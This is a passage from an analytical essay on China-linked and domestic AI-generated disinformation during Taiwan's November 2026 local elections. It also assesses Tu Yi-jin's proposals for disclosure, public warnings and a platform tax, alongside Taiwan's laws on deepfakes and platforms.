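AI-made video was much more prominent before the local elections of 28 November 2026. BBC Verify and The Reporter, a Taiwanese investigative outlet, found more than 500 deepfake videos about DPP politicians from a network with links to China, according to 洪 (2026), in *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣*. Most carried the watermark "noxparable" or came from accounts of that name. One put the face of Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei, on a man taking drugs. Shen denied it and took legal action. Others mocked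 Lai by showing him in a McDonald's uniform or children's clothes, and this mockery can work even if viewers know the videos are fake.

The videos had drawn tens of millions of views since May 2025, more than half of them in the four months before the election. If the total was at least 20 million, the average was at least around 40,000 views per video, although a few popular ones may account for most of the total. This is far from the "practically no engagement" of 2024, and Wendiggensen's finding shouldn't be applied to 2026. But views can include repeat viewings, automated traffic and people outside Taiwan, and they don't measure the videos' effect on votes.

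The investigators found several kinds of evidence of a Chinese connection. Some of the accounts that spread the videos had ties to Borderless, a Chinese company that Taiwan's National Security Bureau had previously accused of cognitive warfare. Accounts posing as Taiwanese used simplified characters, which Taiwan doesn't use, and many gave their location as mainland China or Hong Kong. They also posted mostly during office hours, which is weaker evidence because people in Taipei keep the same hours.

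Taiwanese officials made a separate count and told Meta that some 260 accounts had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos, most of them aimed at DPP politicians and policies, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report. The videos had 2.35 million interactions such as comments and shares, or about 1,100 per video. Interactions take more effort than views, but fake accounts can produce both. The officials' total may overlap with the BBC's, so the two shouldn't be added together.

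### Coordination without evidence of AI

Much of the 2026 evidence concerns fake accounts and has little to do with AI. In March, Meta described a Chinese network, apparently run by hand, that bought $15,000 of advertisements. According to Jao, the network routed its internet connections through Taiwan to look local and paid in three currencies.

The Taiwanese government also flagged 2,400 accounts on Meta's Threads platform. They fell into 27 clusters with similar Chinese names and different numbers, and 74% of them gave China as their location. An official told Reuters that such accounts often began by posting about subjects like fortune-telling, then attacked the government and said they would not vote. Meta replied that the accounts it had removed were low-quality fakes, most without followers, and that none had posted about the election.

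These statements are easier to reconcile if Meta removed the accounts before they began posting about politics, since most had opened within the previous four months. The 260 video accounts were probably included in the "nearly 2,700" in Reuters' opening sentence, because 260 and 2,400 add up to 2,660. If so, Meta's statement that none of the accounts had touched on the election conflicts with the government's description of the videos, though Meta may have been speaking only about the 2,400.

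Doublethink Lab's findings from December 2026 show that some suspected Chinese accounts on Threads reached far more people. They published thousands of posts, mostly critical of the DPP. Posts from 100 of the accounts attracted more than 25 million views, an average of more than 250,000 per account, according to CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026). These figures are evidence of the posts' reach, which would be just as worrying if people had written them all.

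The National Security Bureau recorded more than 2.5 million disputed messages in the first nine months of 2026, almost 50% more than in the same period of 2025, the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN reported. Better monitoring could account for part of the rise, and the total doesn't separate AI-made messages from the rest.

### Personas built over months

Research by Vanderbilt University and Doublethink Lab provides the best support for Tu's claim about lifelike accounts. *Personas falsas impulsionadas por IA estão em ação nas eleições de Taiwan* (Barnes, 2026), a New York Times article in Portuguese translation, describes accounts that first post about food, animals or celebrities, or share sexualised pictures. According to *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (webindia123, 2026), a summary of the Times's reporting, some posted provocative AI-generated images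 on Instagram for months before introducing politics on Threads as the elections approached. Others appeared to support the DPP but amplified Beijing's messages by interacting with pro-China accounts.

The researchers used a Vanderbilt tool that looks for differences in tone, word choice and language patterns between people and automated accounts. In October and November it detected conventional fake accounts, AI-driven ones, and mixtures that the team called "cyberborgs", which combine AI-generated images with content from human operators. Such detection is getting harder because ordinary users also ask chatbots to write their posts, so AI-sounding prose alone is weak evidence that an account is fake.

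The study supports Tu's remark that fake accounts now have profiles and timelines. Its support for his other point, that some can reply to users, is less clear because a person seems to write a cyberborg's replies. Some of the accounts were active during office hours, which also suggests human staff. AI can quickly give such a persona a face and months of pictures, and the operator can spend the time saved on conversation.

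The researchers began their investigation because they had found that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, was developing AI tools for disinformation. An earlier Vanderbilt study concluded that GoLaxy was exploring messages tailored to people with particular views, the targeting Tu warned about in 2024. In October 2026 Taiwan's security authorities said publicly that China was using systems such as GoLaxy's to generate personas in bulk and personalise persuasion, SETN reported. But the Vanderbilt team's investigation of the 2026 campaign did not establish that anyone had carried out such targeting, so the evidence for tailored messages is still considerably weaker than the evidence for lifelike accounts.

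### The "Blue Sky" accusations

One of the biggest online scandals of the final week may have had little to do with China. An anonymous account called "Blue Sky" published 47 posts on X that used AI images and text to insinuate, without real evidence, that several DPP politicians were involved in sex scandals. The news site Newtalk blamed online armies loyal to the KMT, the TPP and China for spreading the posts, but a scholar it interviewed said the BBC's discovery of a Chinese deepfake network wasn't enough to conclude that foreigners were behind Blue Sky.

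Tu's lab reached a similar view after the election. In a report with the German Institute Taipei, which represents Germany in Taiwan, the lab found 641 coordinated accounts that posted little but commented heavily on Facebook. About 90% of the posts came in the 72 hours before the vote. The lab found no involvement by Chinese state media and few posts from abroad, and described the operation as highly local, according to SETN's *抹黑沈伯洋「藍色天空」手法全曝光！杜奕瑾揭641網軍跨戰場洗版* (2026).

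The lab deserves some credit for publishing a result that doesn't fit its founder's usual emphasis on China. But the absence of foreign posts is limited evidence against Chinese involvement, since the network Meta described in March had used Taiwanese connections to look local. An operator in China could also avoid involving state media.

The coordinated accounts also encouraged readers to put questions to Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. The lab interpreted this as a way around moderation. A comment that only tells people to ask a chatbot may contain nothing for a moderator to remove. A website that archived the Blue Sky posts presented screenshots of a conversation with Grok, xAI's chatbot, as a kind of authentication, but stated elsewhere that archiving a post didn't mean it was true.

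The scholar told Newtalk that this leaves voters with two problems: anyone can fabricate a scandal cheaply, and anyone facing a real accusation can call it a deepfake. People can also use suspicion of fake accounts to dismiss posts in the same way. Chew (2026) reports in *Tackling doubt and distrust* that in mid-October a Taiwanese politician insinuated that people posting in support of Shen were paid propagandists. Experts told Chew that disinformation can erode trust in democracy even if it doesn't directly influence how people vote. The view counts and account totals from 2026 don't measure that loss of trust.

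## What Tu wants democracies to do

At the Columbia University panel in March 2024, Tu favored what he called information manipulation disclosure over fact-checking and content moderation, the Taipei Times reported. Under this approach, investigators publish which accounts are coordinated and which narratives they push, and the posts stay online. He said fact-checking and content moderation would both be difficult in Taiwan because people would call them attacks on free speech and argue about what counts as a fact.

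### Disclosure and who should do it

Disclosure suits a divided country because it doesn't require anyone to give up an opinion. A reader who thinks the government handled the egg shortage badly can still think so after learning that several hundred of the accounts posting that view are coordinated. But calling an account part of a troll group is an accusation against its owner. A fair system would need a published method, a list that others can test, and a way for people to get their names off it.

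Tu wants independent groups to do this work. He told the National Endowment for Democracy in 2024 that governments should support partnerships with civil society through policy and law but "should not be the principal evaluators". His own lab would be an obvious candidate, which is a good reason to have several evaluators work from the same data.

Paying for them is difficult. Cofacts, a volunteer fact-checking service, takes no government money, and its co-founder Billion Lee said in the same interview that a change of ruling party would therefore not affect its work. Schneider instead recommends tax funding, modeled on public broadcasting, because American aid cuts have shown how quickly foreign money can disappear. Tax funding could work if neither the ruling party nor the opposition could cut it off, but it would be hard to get Taiwan's legislature to agree to that.

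The evaluators would also need information that only the platforms have. In 2022, according to the Taiwan FactCheck Center, Tu called on platforms to let outside researchers examine the posts they remove and the rules they apply, and to explain their algorithms clearly to the public. Two years later he complained that companies disclaim responsibility for what their algorithms do and then call the algorithms confidential. Explaining a removal to the person who wrote the post is fairly simple, but publishing exactly how a platform ranks posts is riskier because manipulators would read the explanation too. Giving vetted researchers access may be better than publishing everything.

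### The case for checking claims

Tu's method works on public discussions, where software can detect which accounts appear together. Much of Taiwan's conversation happens in closed chat groups, where Lee pointed out that outsiders can hardly monitor manipulation. Cofacts relies instead on the people who receive suspicious messages to forward them to its chatbot, which searches a database of more than 100,000 entries for an existing answer. More than 2,000 volunteers have contributed since 2016.

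Fact-checking also tells people whether a claim is true, which is usually what they want to know. One fact-checker told Schneider that many requests concern investments, government policy and welfare, because people rely on those policies in their daily lives. Someone worried about a pension wants to know whether the rules have changed, and learning that a coordinated account spread the rumour doesn't tell them.

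Fact-checking struggles with volume. Hung and colleagues say the falsehoods in the Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen spread so widely that they overwhelmed attempts to correct them. When the same accounts post hundreds of versions of a falsehood, disclosing those accounts can deal with every version at once. Fact-checkers also tend to avoid saying who is behind a false message, because they don't want to be drawn into partisan arguments. For much the same reason, Tu identifies the accounts and doesn't rule on their claims.

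In the 2022 interview, Tu urged people to check what they receive and to correct false claims directly, including in their own families. He joked that people used to ask whether your mother knew you were posting rubbish online, and should now ask whether you know she is posting fake news. He seems to object to an authority deciding what is true for everyone, rather than to checking itself. But if he meant in 2024 that Taiwan had largely replaced fact-checking with disclosure, he went too far. Schneider found several active fact-checking organisations in 2025, and government agencies have to respond to problematic claims within 24 hours.

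### Warnings modelled on anti-fraud campaigns

On the Taiwan Frontlines podcast, online by April 2026, Hsu asked Tu which two or three AI defences Taiwan should fund. Tu put real-time detection first. He then wanted to teach the public how manipulation works, as anti-fraud campaigns teach people to recognise a scam, and to distribute trustworthy information more widely so that false stories don't spread faster than it does.

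Speed matters most in an emergency. An analyst told Schneider that a fake could do its damage in the 15 minutes before anyone exposed it. But a system that measures how often accounts appear together has little to measure that soon, particularly if the accounts are new. Whoever issues the warning will have to either wait or accept more mistakes.

Taiwan has tried something close to Tu's warnings. In *Taiwan using AI to fight disinformation campaigns, former minister says* (Temple-Raston, 2025), Audrey Tang said that officials use AI to "pre-bunk" Chinese operations, which means warning people about a story before it spreads. Tang also said that the government asked the public what it wanted. It texted 200,000 randomly chosen people, and more than 400 joined online discussions about information integrity, in groups of ten with an AI moderator. Consulting the public this way gives a policy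 some backing before officials need it, although people who accept such an invitation may be more interested in the subject than everyone else.

The comparison with fraud is flawed because only the victims of a fake investment scheme believe in it, whereas many Taiwanese sincerely hold views that troll groups also push. Tu's example of a manipulated narrative was that American arms sales bring war to Taiwan. A warning against that narrative would treat voters who had reached the same view independently as victims of a scam.

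Schneider raises a related objection to the language of war, which Tu uses when he talks about information warfare. Schneider accepts that military terms help analysts work out what an attacker is doing, but argues that in public debate they add anxiety to discussions that are already too emotional, which benefits the manipulators. They may also push people who hold disputed views towards the real adversary. He inferred both risks from how his interviewees talked and didn't measure whether such language alienates anyone. The second risk still seems likely, because people rarely change their minds when told they are helping the enemy.

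He advises staying calm, using humour, and spending money on slow face-to-face work. Fake News Cleaners volunteers, for example, hold media-literacy sessions in temples, churches and schools, and start with subjects their audience cares about, such as health or video games. Tu's warnings could meet most of Schneider's objection if they described the technique without commenting on the opinion. A warning such as "Three hundred accounts opened this week are posting this story" gives people something to check without insulting those who agree with the story.

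### A tax on manipulation

Tu's most ambitious proposal is that governments tax platforms that don't remove as much manipulation as possible. He made it on the podcast when Hsu pressed him on how he would solve the problem. Tu said he supported regulation like the European Union's and compared manipulation to carbon dioxide. Governments tax companies that emit a lot of it because the emissions damage a shared environment. Platforms, he said, earn money from fake accounts and fake traffic while society bears the harm. They then earn more when the Taiwanese government has to buy additional advertisements from them to get accurate information to the public.

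The economic reasoning for a tax is sound. A platform that removes a popular fake account pays for the search and loses the traffic, so it has little financial reason to look hard, and a tax would give it one. But Tu's evidence for the profits was an unnamed study of fraudulent traffic and advertising on Facebook. Scammers pay for their advertisements, whereas a troll comment is free to post and earns the platform money only if it keeps real users on the page. Some of the accounts earn nothing. Meta told Reuters that most of the Threads accounts Taiwan flagged in November 2026 had no followers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta removes thousands of accounts flagged by Taiwan in China influence probe*.

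Tu didn't say what the tax would apply to, how high it would be, or who would measure it. Carbon dioxide is easier to tax because a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from, and a government can estimate emissions from the fuel a company burns. Manipulation has no comparable unit. A tax per fake account would charge the same for an account with no followers as for one with a million. A tax on revenue would fit Tu's reasoning, but someone would have to work out how much advertising income each post earned. Views by real users are probably the best available measure, though only the platforms have those figures.

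It therefore matters who measures the manipulation. If platforms report manipulation on their own sites, they can cut their tax bill by looking less carefully. If outside groups such as Tu's lab measure it, platforms can cut the bill by giving them less data, and the lab's error rate is unknown. The tax would need an auditor with a legal right to see platform data, so the transparency Tu has demanded since 2022 would have to come first.

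The tax could also make platforms delete ordinary people's posts. Suppose a post earns a platform *r*, the tax on a coordinated post that stays up is *t*, and the platform's software gives a probability *p* that the post is coordinated. A platform that cares only about money will remove the post when the expected tax is higher than the earnings:

p × t > r

If a post earns one cent and the tax is ten cents (both figures are invented), the platform will remove anything with more than a 10% chance of being coordinated. At that threshold, up to nine in ten of the borderline posts it deletes would come from innocent people. A penalty *f* for each wrongful removal changes the calculation:

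p × t > r + (1 − p) × f

A penalty of ten cents raises the threshold from 10% to 55%. Without the penalty, Tu's tax would push the same company to remove more posts. The penalty would only work if people could find out that a platform had removed their posts and could appeal to someone outside the company. Tu should be sympathetic, since he has complained about Facebook's removals himself.

### Removing accounts without removing opinions

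In 2024 Tu contrasted disclosure with content moderation, and in 2026 he wanted platforms to remove manipulation. These positions are compatible only if platforms remove accounts for coordinated deception and not for the opinions they express. He probably meant this, because he also said on the podcast that democracies need ways to detect attacks without censoring information. Several of the people Schneider interviewed wanted the same rule. One analyst did not object to people spreading pro-Chinese views but wanted the authorities to step in against anyone spreading them with "an army of inauthentic social media accounts".

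Even this rule would have political effects. If most coordinated accounts attack the DPP, removing them will mostly remove criticism of the DPP, and opposition supporters will notice. They will trust the result only if they trust whoever drew up the list. The Threads removals of November 2026 followed half of Tu's advice. Officials chose the accounts for signs of coordination, but the government did the evaluation itself and kept its reports internal. Meta said its own systems had already disabled many of the accounts, which is some reassurance that the list wasn't simply political.

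Tu's plan to amplify trustworthy information is harder to reconcile with his other proposals. Software that tracks behaviour can identify posts by real people, and Tu described the material he wanted to amplify as "the real humans' statements". But real people are often wrong. If a platform promotes only accurate statements, someone has to decide which ones are accurate, and that brings back the argument about facts that Tu wanted to avoid.

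### What Taiwan has done

Taiwan came closest to regulating platforms in June 2022, when the National Communications Commission proposed a digital intermediary services act modelled on the EU's Digital Services Act. Special rules would have applied to platforms with more than 2.3 million users in Taiwan, the Taipei Times reported, with fines of up to NT$10 million (about US$336,000), a small sum for a company the size of Meta.

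The draft contained much of what Tu wanted. Lin and Yang, two lawyers who opposed it, explain in *The Shared Challenge of Regulating Online Platforms* that platforms would have had to tell users about removals, hear their objections, name their advertisers and publish annual transparency reports. But the draft would also have let government agencies ask a court to order the removal of illegal content, and make platforms label suspect information as possibly untrue while the court decided. In one survey, 57.1% of respondents opposed the draft's approach to illegal content and 27.7% supported it. According to one of Schneider's interviewees, the KMT accused the DPP of planning "internet martial law", a powerful charge in Taiwan, which was under martial law until 1987.

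The commission withdrew the draft before it reached the legislature. After the DPP did badly in the local elections that November, some people blamed the bill, and the commission's chairman said he wouldn't push it without a public consensus, according to the Taipei Times (2022). Tu said on the podcast that Taiwan has trouble regulating because big technology companies don't bother with its rules. The companies objected to the draft, but public opposition and party politics did at least as much to stop it.

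The commission has since turned to voluntary measures. In December 2025 it published guidelines on user appeals and transparency reports and promised to publish what five large platforms were doing about them, according to iThome's *NCC* page. In June 2026 it added a guide to cooperation among government, companies, civil society and academics (中央社, *NCC彙整實務案例 發布MSP網路內容治理模式運作參考*, 2026). It also advised broadcasters to disclose AI-generated material in the news (Focus Taiwan, *Broadcast media regulator issues guidelines on AI-generated content*, 2026). These steps are close to Tu's ideas about openness but give platforms no new legal duties.

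The Artificial Intelligence Basic Act doesn't fill the gap. It took effect on 14 January 2026 and commits the government to principles including transparency and explainability, but it places no obligations on private companies, according to Li and Hsiung in *AI Watch*. A risk framework that the digital ministry issued in July helps other ministries assess their uses of AI and review their own rules, the Central News Agency reported.

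Taiwan has binding rules for fraud. Its 2024 anti-fraud act requires platforms to appoint a legal representative in Taiwan, and a regulator told Schneider that this might one day help hold them responsible for disinformation too. An opposition legislator told Schneider that he woke up to find his account disabled on suspicion of fraud and had nobody to call. Treating manipulation like fraud would probably lead to more such complaints.

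The legislature also amended the election laws in 2023 to set prison sentences of up to seven years for making or spreading deepfake audio or video to influence a result, as Hung and colleagues note. The amendments let candidates ask the police to examine a recording. If the police confirm that it is a deepfake, the candidate can demand its removal, and platforms have two days to comply or face a fine. Lin (2026) reports in *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works* that the election commission had received no removal requests by May 2026.

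Lin blames the law's narrow scope, among other things. Only candidates, prospective candidates and people involved in a recall vote can use the removal procedure. Even they have to wait for the official election notice, which usually comes 40 to 120 days before polling day. The fake recording of Ko in August 2023 came too early. Lai wasn't a candidate in 2026, so he couldn't have used the procedure against deepfakes mocking him. The police also have to establish that a recording is fake, which they couldn't do in 2023 with a video that purportedly showed the vice-premier entering a hotel room with a woman.

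An argument over a parody in July 2026 shows why lawmakers wrote the law so narrowly. Wei Chun-yu, a satirist affiliated with the KMT, released a video whose speaker, in a voice almost identical to Lai's, introduced himself as benzopyrene, a carcinogen that had contaminated cooking oil. Police came to Wei's home within two days. Wei said they asked whether he would take the video down, while the police agency said they had only been checking facts. The Presidential Office argued that the law protects parody but not the unauthorised use of someone's voice, and the KMT alleged attempted censorship. Tu's rule would have avoided the quarrel, because Wei posted alone and openly, without a network of fake accounts.

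*選舉期間警受理假訊息316案 移送188件、多集中FB與Threads* (林, 2026) reports that police took on 316 disinformation cases during the campaign for the November 2026 elections and referred 188 of them, involving 249 people, for further action. Police also found 21 deepfakes, 13 of which came under the election law. These figures reflect police work more than the amount of disinformation, and a referral isn't a conviction. The head of the police agency said the election law covers deepfake audio and video but may need amending to cover text and images. One fake from October was a still image, a film poster showing Taipei's KMT mayor Chiang Wan-an as a gunman eliminating his opponents. According to Chew, his campaign reported the poster to the police and announced that it hadn't made it.

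On 3 December the Interior Ministry said it would work with other agencies and companies on a way to take down other kinds of disinformation, which platforms currently handle under their own rules. The objections of 2022 will probably return if officials decide what is false. Tu would prefer an independent body that decides only which accounts are coordinated. That should be easier to defend, but it would not address a damaging fake that one person posts from one real account.
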